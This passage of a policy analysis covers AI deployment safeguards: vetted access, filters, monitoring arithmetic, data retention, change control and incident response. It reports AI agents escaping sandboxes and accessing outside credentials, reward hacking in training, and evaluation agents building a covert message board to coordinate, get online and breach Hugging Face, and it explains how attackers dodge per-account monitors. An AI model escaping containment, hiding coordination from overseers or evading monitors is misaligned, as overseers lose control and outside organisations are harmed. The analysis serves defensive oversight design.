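None of this supports the release of Mythos, which depends on customers being honest, keeping their keys safe and controlling their agents. Vetting customers doesn't help them control their agents, and an honest customer's agent can still misbehave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running software. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox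 in 21% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping, so neither figure predicts ordinary behaviour. Mythos 5.1 is also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify, which matters more once the filters are looser.

A third version is Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan code and suggest fixes for people to review. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without joining the vetting programme. Its safety depends on how tightly the product limits what customers can ask the model to do.

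GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's restricted version of Astra, needs yet more evidence because its weights are different, so the results of tests on Astra's abilities and refusals may not hold for it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. OpenAI rated it separately, at "Critical", the top level of its framework. OpenAI first gave access to selected customers, whose requests must come from approved networks by default, and it checks whether the model's behaviour matches each user's permissions.

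The total risk from exemptions also grows with their number. If each exempt organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of its key, and the losses are independent, the chance of at least one loss is about 10% with 100 organisations and 63% with 1,000. These figures are invented, but both companies are expanding access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions recently expanded vetting programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. To admit ten times as many organisations without raising the total risk, a developer would have to make each one about ten times less likely to lose control of its key.

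### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers, including the makers of the Llama and DeepSeek models that Gringras tested, publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run a model on their own computers, where the developer has no interface, filters, account checks or way to cut off access. The only remaining safeguard is the model's refusals, which the user can train away. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can release a better version but can't recall the old one.

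In its 2025 report, Anthropic treated a similar outcome as a threat, since an attacker might steal the weights, remove the safeguards and make the model widely available. Anthropic thought this unlikely because of its security, but a developer that releases open weights accepts the same outcome from the start.

The developer therefore can't guarantee a fixed minimum of safeguards at the interface, so its argument that misuse won't cause serious harm has to rest on what the model can't do. Its testers should fine-tune the model as hard as a well-funded attacker would, and leave a safety margin for future tools. If the model is already capable of serious harm, instructions and licence terms can't make up for the missing filters.

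Protection against ordinary mistakes holds up much better. If the hospital ran an open model, a nurse could still decide every case and the assistant could still have read-only access. The hospital could also keep patients' data on its own machines and spend as long as it liked testing the exact version it uses.

### The cost of a strict minimum

Anthropic tuned the filters cautiously when it launched the first Fable model in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. If they triggered in 4% of sessions, and one session in 100,000 were a serious attempt at misuse, the filters would trigger in about 4,000 sessions for each serious attempt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions they affected "sometimes comically"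 broad.

When a filter is triggered, Fable's users usually get a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal, so a false alarm does less harm. But if the hospital used Fable 5.2 and a nurse's question about an unusual infection triggered the biology filter, Claude Opus 5 would answer. The hospital may have tested only Fable, in which case a model it hadn't tested would be answering some of its hardest questions.

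False alarms can also stop people from defending themselves. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says Hugging Face's staff couldn't use frontier models while responding to the attack on their company. He thinks OpenAI's access tier for approved defenders fixes this. But the model in that tier completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, so many defenders will still run into refusals.

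Some security researchers say that the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch. The strength of this argument depends on how capable the open models are. If they can do what the filtered model can, the filter mostly inconveniences honest users, but if they are well behind, it still denies attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere.

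Better filters can reduce the conflict. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 intervened in 85% fewer medical or biology questions, and that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, so the developer also has to test the filters on harmful requests. Anthropic did this for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 and found the model about as hard for an automated attacker to beat as Fable 5. It says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those in 5.1.

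A strict minimum is easiest to justify when it blocks few legitimate uses. A ban on help with biological weapons meets this condition fairly well, although the filters that enforce it also catch ordinary biology. Cybersecurity is harder, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Anthropic tries to separate them by asking which side gains more from a task. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Some defenders have only the compiled program and need an exemption.

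## Monitoring many deployments at once

A filter checks a request within seconds, usually without access to the same customer's requests from previous days. Monitoring examines traffic afterwards and over longer periods, so it can find misuse that the filters let through and ordinary mistakes that they aren't designed to detect. It works only if records are kept and other people or programs are allowed to read them.

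### What each organisation can see

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) collects what practitioners say about monitoring AI after release. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part in three workshops in April and May 2025. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the papers by topic. This method can show which problems practitioners mention, but not how common those problems are.

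The NIST report divides monitoring into six categories. The table applies them to the invented triage assistant.

| Category | What it asks | Example | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of urgent cases it underrates | Hospital, once it knows how ill the patients were |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Slow or missing answers at night | Vendor, cloud platform |
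| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | How often nurses overrule it | Hospital |
| Security | Does it withstand attacks and misuse? | Someone uses a nurse's login to ask about pathogens | Developer, platform, hospital |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Nurses use it for children, which the contract forbids | Hospital |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people broadly? | One group of patients waits longer across many hospitals | Nobody, until hospitals combine their records |

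No organisation holds all of this evidence. When a nurse uses the assistant, the developer's log may show the question and answer, the vendor's log which patient record the scaffold looked up, and the hospital's log what the nurse decided. If the logs don't share a session number, nobody can match a bad answer to a patient who waited too long because of it. Practitioners told NIST that scattered logs were a barrier to monitoring.

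Sharing what the logs contain is also difficult. A developer often doesn't know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information on. Even a willing deployer may have logs containing personal data it can't legally share, or may have promised its customers confidentiality. Workshop participants were also unsure where to report strange model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws. Employers' logs don't record what employees do with AI through personal accounts, and participants found it hard to track what happens to open-weight models.

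A shared session number would solve part of the problem with little effort. The hospital could tell the developer that the answer in session 8841 was wrong without sending the patient's record. The developer could then check which model version and filters had handled that session, if it had kept at least those details.

A larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers concerned human factors, and a smaller share concerned security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected how people interact with deployed systems. A developer that based its monitoring on published research might detect jailbreaks well but learn little about nurses who have stopped checking the assistant's advice.

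### The dispute over 30 days of data

Under zero data retention, filters can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones, because those aren't stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes misuse that goes undetected as a result. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many small tasks that look harmless individually.

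From 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore required conversations with its most capable class of models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to be retained for 30 days. By default, its staff can't read these conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it. A log that reviewers can't alter records every access. Eligible customers can see when a reviewer has viewed their content, although Anthropic's *Access Transparency* excludes automated processing from that record. Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*.

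Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had predicted the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms.

Regulated companies mostly accepted the security argument, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). But Anthropic would become one more organisation holding their data, so they would have to notify their customers and change contracts. Many also work under rules about who may read legal advice, drug-safety reports and similar material, and they wanted their own cleared staff to do the reviewing. Help Net Security also points out that Anthropic has argued for storing data for a meaningful period without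 showing why it should be 30 days.

In August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention instead of following Anthropic's rule. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also introduced Private Safety Processing, which searches related conversations for signs of misuse without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said the two companies had arrived at "the same solution", according to The Stack. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers.

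### How customer-held monitoring works

A public beta of EFS opened on 23 November. For a customer such as the bank, it works roughly like this:

1. Prompts and answers go into storage in the bank's own cloud account, encrypted with the bank's keys.
2. Anthropic's software scans the stored data for suspicious patterns across requests. On Amazon's Bedrock platform and on Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs these safeguards.
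3. If the software finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which gives the type of harm and the identification numbers of the flagged conversations but none of their text.
4. The bank's security team investigates and, according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports back to Anthropic.

Investigating an alert may require another copy of the conversations. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that EFS stores its safety records in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. The bank already keeps full logs, but a hospital that keeps none might receive an alert it can't investigate.

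Exame also reports that, on Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests through the main programming interface but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. Ordinary zero data retention also has exceptions, such as code execution, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. A customer with either arrangement still has to check each feature it uses.

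| | Anthropic's standard terms for its most capable models | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations stay | With Anthropic or a cloud platform, for 30 days | In the customer's cloud account, for 30 days | On the customer's systems, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys |
| Who at the developer can read flagged ones | A few approved reviewers | Nobody | Nobody, except for images that may show child sexual abuse |
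| What the developer learns | The content, if a reviewer opens it | That there is an alert, plus data about the monitoring | The type of risk and its severity |
| Who investigates | Developer | Customer | Customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| Status in late November 2026 | In force | Public beta, with Microsoft's platform still to come | Rollout reportedly began in September |

In late November, Anthropic still listed 30 days as the default minimum retention period for Mythos and Fable 5.1. EFS changes who holds the data during that time. The September coverage overstated this change, and Willing (2026) described it as a reversal in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

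Since September, Anthropic has also let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for internal applications until they move to EFS. Anthropic can't search these customers' past traffic because none is stored, so it has temporarily accepted the gap that the 30-day rule was meant to close.

There is less evidence about OpenAI's system. The Russian-language *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) says the system's rollout began in September, as planned. OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. Any monitoring would then have to run inside the same protected hardware.

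### What is lost when the developer can't read an alert

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a person reviewing flags is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under EFS, that person works for the customer. This is often an improvement because a bank's staff, for example, know whether an attack on its payment system was a planned exercise, while an outsider might need days to find out.

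The arrangement works badly when the customer is the attacker. If a front company uses a model to plan break-ins, it learns from the alert which sessions looked suspicious. Anthropic gets an alert too, and OpenAI can act on the category and severity it receives. But each would have to decide whether to suspend a paying customer based on a label its staff can't check.

Without the text, a developer also finds it harder to connect incidents at different customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If a similar attacker used keys stolen from ten companies, each company would see a few odd sessions. The developer might see ten alerts in the same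 category, but it couldn't tell whether they involved the same script or ten unrelated events.

The developer loses training material as well. Anthropic's rapid response to jailbreaks in 2025 depended on retraining its classifiers on variations of captured attacks, which requires the text of at least one attack. A customer could share that text, but may not want to if the conversation also contains patients' details.

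A large bank can have someone watching for alerts all night, while a small hospital may have one person who handles all of its IT. In the design Anthropic announced in September, customer-owned storage and fully automated review were separate options, so a hospital could apparently hold its own data and still let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged conversations. A safety framework could let customers turn off the developer's review only if they name the people who will read the alerts and agree to a deadline. The developer could also send occasional test alerts to check whether anyone responds.

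### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a fleet handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The detector flags 95% of harmful sessions (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking a day's alarms takes about 830 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. These reviewers would probably start to miss the real alarms, as nurses do when they get too many sepsis alerts.

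Staged review reduces the work. A fast detector that uses little compute checks every session, a slower and more capable model reads only the sessions the detector flags, and people read the sessions that model keeps. In the table, the slower model keeps 95% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones, and the human reviewers keep 90% and 1%.

| After this stage | Harmful sessions left | Harmless sessions left | Share that is harmful |
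|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Fast detector | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Slower model | 9.0 | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| Human review | 8.1 | 1 | 9 in 10 |

People now have 109 sessions to read, which takes about nine hours. But each stage misses a few real cases, so the whole process catches 81% of them, compared with 95% for the fast detector alone.

The figures in the table also depend on the slower model doing as well on flagged sessions as its error rates suggest. If both models treat any discussion of infections as suspicious, the slower one might clear only half the false alarms and leave 5,000 for people to read. Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes. A developer should therefore measure each stage on the sessions that reach it, since results on a general test set may be too optimistic.

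Sending alarms to customers does not improve the ratio of false alarms to real ones. If 10,000 customers of equal size each received their own alarms straight from the fast detector, a typical customer would get one false alarm a day and a real one about every three years. Even a diligent security team would struggle to take the daily alarm seriously. If the slower model screened the alarms first, each customer would get a false one about every 100 days. Monitoring by customers therefore needs better automated screening than monitoring by the developer, whose reviewers see every alarm and get regular practice with real cases.

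### Counting flags across sessions

The calculation so far treats every session separately. Now suppose that an attacker spreads a project over 30 sessions in a month, and each looks so ordinary that the detector has only a 20% chance of flagging it. The developer decides to investigate any account with at least three flags in a month. The chance that it investigates this attacker is

1 − (0.8³⁰ + 30 × 0.2 × 0.8²⁹ + 435 × 0.2² × 0.8²⁸) ≈ 96%

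The terms in brackets are the chances of zero, one and two flags. For a harmless account with 30 sessions, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of reaching three flags is about 1 in 250,000. If the fleet's 300 million monthly sessions came from 10 million such accounts, the developer would investigate about 40 harmless accounts a month. If it investigated every flag instead, it would investigate about 300,000 false alarms a month.

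This rule doesn't need stored conversations, because the developer only has to keep a count of the flags. A detector that already works under zero data retention could supply the flags. Storing the text lets the developer do more, such as notice that 30 innocent-looking requests are parts of one attack, or search last month's traffic for a jailbreak discovered today. The case for retention is therefore strongest for attacks whose individual steps raise no flag.

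Counting works less well when flags aren't independent. A hospital's infection specialist may trigger the biology detector in a fifth of her sessions, as often as the attacker does, so the developer can't tell them apart by counting flags. Attackers can also avoid detection by spreading their sessions across accounts or over time. If the attacker runs three of the 30 sessions from each of ten accounts, the chance that any account reaches three flags drops to about 8%. If the developer counts flags over a week and the attacker runs seven sessions a week from one account, the chance of detection in a given week is about 15%.

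These examples show why it matters how long the monitoring window is and whether the software can compare different accounts. Anthropic has not said how long the window in EFS is. Keeping the length secret makes it harder for attackers to plan around it, but also prevents customers from working out what the system would miss. An independent auditor could check the length without publishing it.

### A baseline for each group

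Monitoring also has to detect drift, the gradual or sudden changes that make earlier test results less reliable. Imagine that hospitals using the triage assistant account for 0.5% of a fleet's traffic. After an update, the share of their sessions with a serious mistake rises from 1% to 5%, while it stays at 1% everywhere else. The fleet average becomes

0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 5% = 1.02%

The average failure rate would barely change, although the hospitals now have five times as many failures. A random sample would not help much. If the developer grades 10,000 sessions a day from all deployments, only about 50 come from hospitals, so it expects 102 failures after the update instead of 100. Chance alone often moves that number by 10 in either direction.

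The developer needs to know the normal failure rate for each group of similar deployments, and to grade enough sessions from each group to detect a change. If it grades 1,000 sessions a day from hospital deployments, a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5% increases the expected number of failures from 10 to 50, which is easy to detect.

When a developer monitors many groups, some will look unusual by chance every day. Suppose there are 1,000 groups, each with a normal failure rate of 1% and 1,000 graded sessions a day, and the developer investigates any group with 22 or more failures in a day. A group with the normal failure rate reaches 22 on fewer than one day in 1,000, so the developer gets less than one false alarm a day on average. A group whose failure rate has doubled to 2% reaches 22 on about one day in three, so the developer would probably notice within a few days.

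This plan requires grading a million sessions a day, a tenth of the fleet's traffic. The developer could save money by sampling low-risk groups, such as agents that send meeting reminders, only once a week or month. It should choose which groups to sample less often based on how much harm an undetected change could do.

Comparing each day's results with the previous month's allows for seasonal changes, such as more patients with flu in winter, but it can miss a slow rise in failures. If the failure rate rose steadily from 1% to 5% over two years, it would go up by less than 0.2 percentage points a month, and the previous month's rate would always be nearly as high. The developer should therefore also compare current results with those from the time of release.

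All of this assumes someone can tell whether an answer was wrong. Rao and colleagues found that correct answers to compare with are often late, expensive or unavailable. The hospital may learn that a patient needed urgent care only hours or days later, and the developer may never learn it. Meanwhile, the hospital can track what it knows immediately, such as the share of cases the assistant rates as urgent, the mix of symptoms, and how often nurses overrule the assistant.

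Changes in these figures are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove the assistant has become worse. If nurses used to overrule it in 10% of cases and now do so in 2%, the assistant may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking. The hospital can find out by planting a few errors and counting how many the nurses catch.

Some harms are spread too thinly to notice in individual cases. If 1,000 patients each wait 20 minutes longer than they should, no single case looks like an incident, but comparing average waiting times before and after the update could reveal the problem. If the hospital has zero data retention, it could calculate the averages and count failures itself, then send the developer only those figures.

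### Monitoring agents inside the developer

Customer confidentiality is less of an obstacle when a developer monitors its own agents. The developer can keep complete records of its in-house research agent, whose errors could affect every later model.

By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to be moving toward what its Frontier Safety Roadmap calls an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development. It wants central records of all critical development activities and plans to use AI to analyse them for security threats and concerning behaviour by employees or models. By the same date, it wants a system that can investigate attacks by outside users with little or no human involvement, at first only for possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

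The internal goal is broad, but it will be hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic has met it, because the public roadmap gives no percentage and doesn't list which activities count as critical. Anthropic has reported one concrete step. It now digitally signs all text passing to and from its models internally. The signatures help reveal whether anyone has altered the text on the way, and they have already exposed one rare but harmless fault.

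The roadmap also describes a check that Anthropic stopped running routinely, in which it reviewed a representative sample of training data and rewards to see whether they fitted the principles it wants Claude to follow. Neither the first review nor a later repeat found anything that other checks had missed. Dropping the routine check may have been sensible, but a monitor can find nothing either because there is nothing to find or because it is too weak. The way to tell is to plant known problems and see whether the monitor catches them.

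Nobody at OpenAI was monitoring the model that escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. A developer could truthfully report that it monitors 99.9% of the traffic from its employees' coding agents and still overlook such a model, because that figure doesn't include models in test environments. It would make sense for OpenAI to report monitoring coverage separately for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

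Measured rates of bad behaviour depend on which outputs are monitored. For example, Anthropic's finding that Mythos rarely worked around safeguards covers only the internal outputs that Anthropic monitored. A model may also behave better when it can tell that someone is watching, so a clean record is only moderately strong evidence of good behaviour.

### A coverage figure that a policy should report

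A safety framework should require developers to publish a *coverage figure*, the share of sessions on which a given monitor actually ran:

coverage = sessions the monitor checked / all sessions the model handled

The developer should get the total number of sessions from a source that the monitoring system doesn't control, such as the servers that run the model. If the developer took both the total and the number of monitored sessions from the monitoring system, any sessions that bypassed it would be missing from both counts, and coverage would look like 100%.

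The table shows what such a report might look like for the invented fleet. The third column gives the share of sessions that a detector checked individually, and the fourth gives the share that it could compare with other sessions.

| Group | Sessions a day | Checked individually | Checked for patterns | Alerts someone reviewed within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 6,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
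| Businesses, developer keeps the data | 3,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Businesses, customer keeps the data | 700,000 | 100% | 100% | Unknown |
| Businesses, nobody keeps the data | 250,000 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Contractors' feedback platform | 40,000 | 0% | 0% | No alerts |
| Agents inside the developer | 10,000 | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Whole fleet | 10,000,000 | 99.6% | 97% | Unknown |

A developer that published only the bottom row could claim 99.6% coverage while nobody was monitoring its contractors. It should therefore publish the figure for every group, or at least the lowest one. Individual checks cover 90% of the in-house agents' sessions, but the missing 10% could include the most dangerous experiments. For such agents, the developer should also report the share of high-risk actions it monitored, such as launching a training run or changing permissions.

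The developer can estimate how well the monitor detects misuse, which coverage does not measure, by planting harmful test sessions and counting how many it flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 90%, but the true value could plausibly be between 78% and 97%. People who did not build the monitor should write the test sessions, since its builders are likely to plant the kinds of misuse they already had in mind.

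The last column matters because an unread alert prevents nothing. Suppose a monitor covers 97% of a group's sessions, flags 90% of the harmful ones it checks, and sends alerts to a team that reviews 80% of them in time. If these rates are independent, the share of harmful sessions that someone reviews in time is

0.97 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 70%

How quickly someone must respond to an alert depends on the deployment. A day may be soon enough when a user would need weeks of help to build a weapon. It is far too long for the bank's agent, which can damage a database in seconds, so the developer or the bank has to limit what that agent can do before anyone reads the alert.

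For customers that keep their own data, the developer can fill in the last column only if those customers report the date and outcome of each alert review. They would not need to share any of the conversation's text. Until they report this, the entry should stay "unknown", and the developer should not count their reviews as a safeguard when it estimates the risk of the whole fleet.

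## Handling changes and incidents across the fleet

When monitoring shows that a deployment has changed or that something has gone wrong, someone has to decide whether the old assessment still holds and, if harm is under way, how much of the fleet to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced these decisions in the summer of 2026, after models they were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

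### Which changes should reopen an assessment

An assessment depends on facts about a deployment, so it should reopen when one of those facts changes. Five kinds of change matter most:

| Change | How it can undermine the old assessment | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Abilities, refusals and responses to instructions may all differ | Dangerous abilities once for the model, then typical cases from each group of deployments |
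| New tool or permission | The tested configuration may no longer include everything in the deployed one | The worst action now possible, and whether anyone could undo it |
| Weaker safeguard | Attackers can look for the weakest deployment | Who can reach it, why they need it and when the exemption ends |
| New sector or type of user | An answer that was safe for one person may harm another | A trial on cases from the new setting |
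| Growth in use | Rare failures become regular, and a shared fault reaches more people | Expected harm, and the loss if every deployment fails together |

Growth in a deployment's use is easy to overlook because it happens without anyone editing a setting. On the risk form with scales that rise by factors of ten, each tenfold increase in use adds one point to the deployment's score, which makes it a natural time for a new review.

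Small changes can also add up. Suppose the bank's coding agent gets access to customer complaints in March, to a shared folder in April and to a few websites in May. Each change looks minor, but by May the agent can read private data and send it outside the bank. Reviewers should therefore compare each proposed configuration with the last one they assessed in full, not just with last month's.

Discovering that a recorded fact was wrong should also count as a change. In Anthropic's incidents, the test environments had internet access while everyone involved believed they had none. A rule that reopens an assessment only when someone changes a setting would not have reopened that one.

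### Fixed intervals, triggers and changes approved in advance

Anthropic produces Risk Reports every three to six months, and two triggers, both involving a more dangerous model, require a separate analysis. It reports changes to safeguards more slowly, generally covering noteworthy ones in its next Risk Report. It says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. If it decides between reports to use a new high-risk model internally, it reviews in the next report whether that decision still looks reasonable.

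A trigger is faster than waiting for the next regular report, but works only if someone recognises the change. Regular reports give people a reason to look for changes that nobody reported, although they may still miss them. Anthropic found one January 2026 incident only in August, months after its February report.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a third approach for medical devices that use AI. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer asks the FDA to approve a range of future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

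A plan for the triage assistant might let the vendor adopt a new version of the model if the assistant underrates no more than 2% of 1,000 replayed urgent cases, with separate limits for children and older patients. The vendor would have to return to the old version if the share of urgent cases underrated in live use exceeded a limit. The plan would not cover letting the assistant order medical tests.

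This approach suits frequent, similar updates, because the hospital and the vendor can agree on the test before either knows the result. It works less well for a more capable general model, because nobody can list its new abilities in advance. A safety framework could combine approved plans for routine updates, triggers for the changes listed in the table, and a regular review to find what the other two miss.

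### A coding agent gains internet access

Suppose the bank wants its coding agent to look up software documentation online. The agent's existing safeguards, such as an engineer's review of each finished change, guard against faulty changes reaching customers.

Internet access adds other risks. The agent could send out code or passwords, follow malicious instructions on a web page, or attack a system the bank doesn't own. The engineer reviewing the finished code would see none of this. The bank also can't undo a password leak the way it can restore corrupted payment records from backups. It needs a new assessment because its year of reviewed changes, though strong evidence about coding mistakes, provides almost no evidence about these harms.

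Reviewers should first ask how much access the agent needs. A stored copy of the documentation might be enough. If not, the bank could allow read-only access to ten named websites and block everything else. It should then test the block from inside the agent's machine and check whether any internal service the agent can use has wider access than the agent.

Some of Anthropic's current rules for outside testers would suit the bank, although they apply to models with reduced cyber safeguards, not to ordinary customers. Testers should verify the network settings before every evaluation and have the model probe its sandbox for weaknesses under close supervision. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because the model can discover that a claim is false. If a run goes outside the permitted scope,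 a monitor configured with that scope should end the run and alert a person.

The bank should also test how the agent behaves when a web page contains harmful instructions. If the agent passes all of 300 independent tests, its failure rate is probably below 1%. At 5,000 code changes a year, that could still mean up to 50 failures, so the bank needs the network block and can't rely on the agent's good behaviour alone.

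An agent's internet access can be unsafe even when it is correctly recorded. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it access.

### Staged release and rollback

If the bank approves the change, it can start with one team of engineers. A developer can likewise release a new model or filter to 1% of traffic, then 10%, then all of it, pausing at each stage to check the results. Suppose an update causes a serious failure in one session in 10,000, and the fleet handles 10 million sessions a day. A full release would cause about 1,000 failures on the first day, while a release to 1% of traffic would cause about 10.

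If a developer releases a change in stages, starting with a random share of traffic, that share may contain too few hospital sessions to reveal a problem in hospitals. The developer could therefore include several hospitals that have agreed to take part in the first stage. Staging also gives little protection against harms that take months to appear, or against attackers who wait for the full release.

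*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. It works only if the developer has kept that version running or can restart it quickly, and if the old version can use data written by the new one. It doesn't undo anything an agent has already done, and it can remove a recent security fix.

Developers can roll back training as well. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Anthropic resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the training tasks, because the model might otherwise have learned the behaviour again.

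A central fix can break some deployments because each one has adapted to the old version. A new model may ignore the instruction that made the hospital's assistant state its assumptions, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues. A stricter biology filter may block questions about infections, and a new answer format may stop a vendor's scaffold from reading the answers. The hospital's results could get worse even if the fleet's average improves.

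Customers could avoid surprises by keeping the old version until they had tested the new one, but this would leave known vulnerabilities unfixed. A safety framework can treat fixes to minimum safeguards differently from other updates. These fixes should apply everywhere at once, with a fallback for deployments that stop working, such as having nurses do triage without the assistant. For other updates, customers could have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to test the new version and report problems.

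### Responding to an incident

Now suppose the bank's agent, with its new web access, posts part of the payment software on a public site. The response has five steps:

1. Contain the deployment. The bank cuts off the agent's network access, suspends its login and replaces any exposed passwords. It preserves the logs and the machine for investigators.
2. Find other deployments with the same feature. The developer looks in its inventory for the same web tool or scaffold version. It also searches traffic for signs of the behaviour, in case the inventory is wrong.
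3. Decide whether to act across the fleet. Suppose switching off the tool in 400 deployments costs $200,000 a day. If the chance of another leak is 2% a day and a leak would cost $20 million, waiting has an expected cost of $400,000 a day. Switching off is cheaper, even though another leak on any given day is unlikely.
4. Notify people. Those who can still prevent harm come first, such as the owner of an exposed account, followed by other customers with the tool and any regulators.
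5. Update the assessment. The developer corrects the current version and any earlier conclusion that relied on the same mistake, as Anthropic did when it revised its February estimate of biological risk.

The developer should decide in advance who may stop a deployment and who may restart it. Otherwise, people under pressure to finish a test or restore a service may restart the deployment as soon as they have fixed the fault they can see.

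### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off the safeguards that its products use so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but many of these sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet.

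According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been using this service since May to leave messages for one another and get online. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes two more chances to stop it. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about.

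Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back online and had built a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. A security alert on 19 July prompted a wider investigation, which linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

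The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant, so they treated the problem as a compromised service. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, but the research model behind most of the attack could recreate it, because OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks the board existed.

The evaluation also still gave agents a reason to look elsewhere for answers, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. A better condition for restarting would have been evidence that the agents could no longer communicate or get online, plus a monitor to detect any new attempt.

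Containing a model that runs in many places was also difficult. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the model's family. Six days later, OpenAI found one more saved version running with little traffic. Checking the servers that run the models, as well as a list of known experiments, might have found it sooner.

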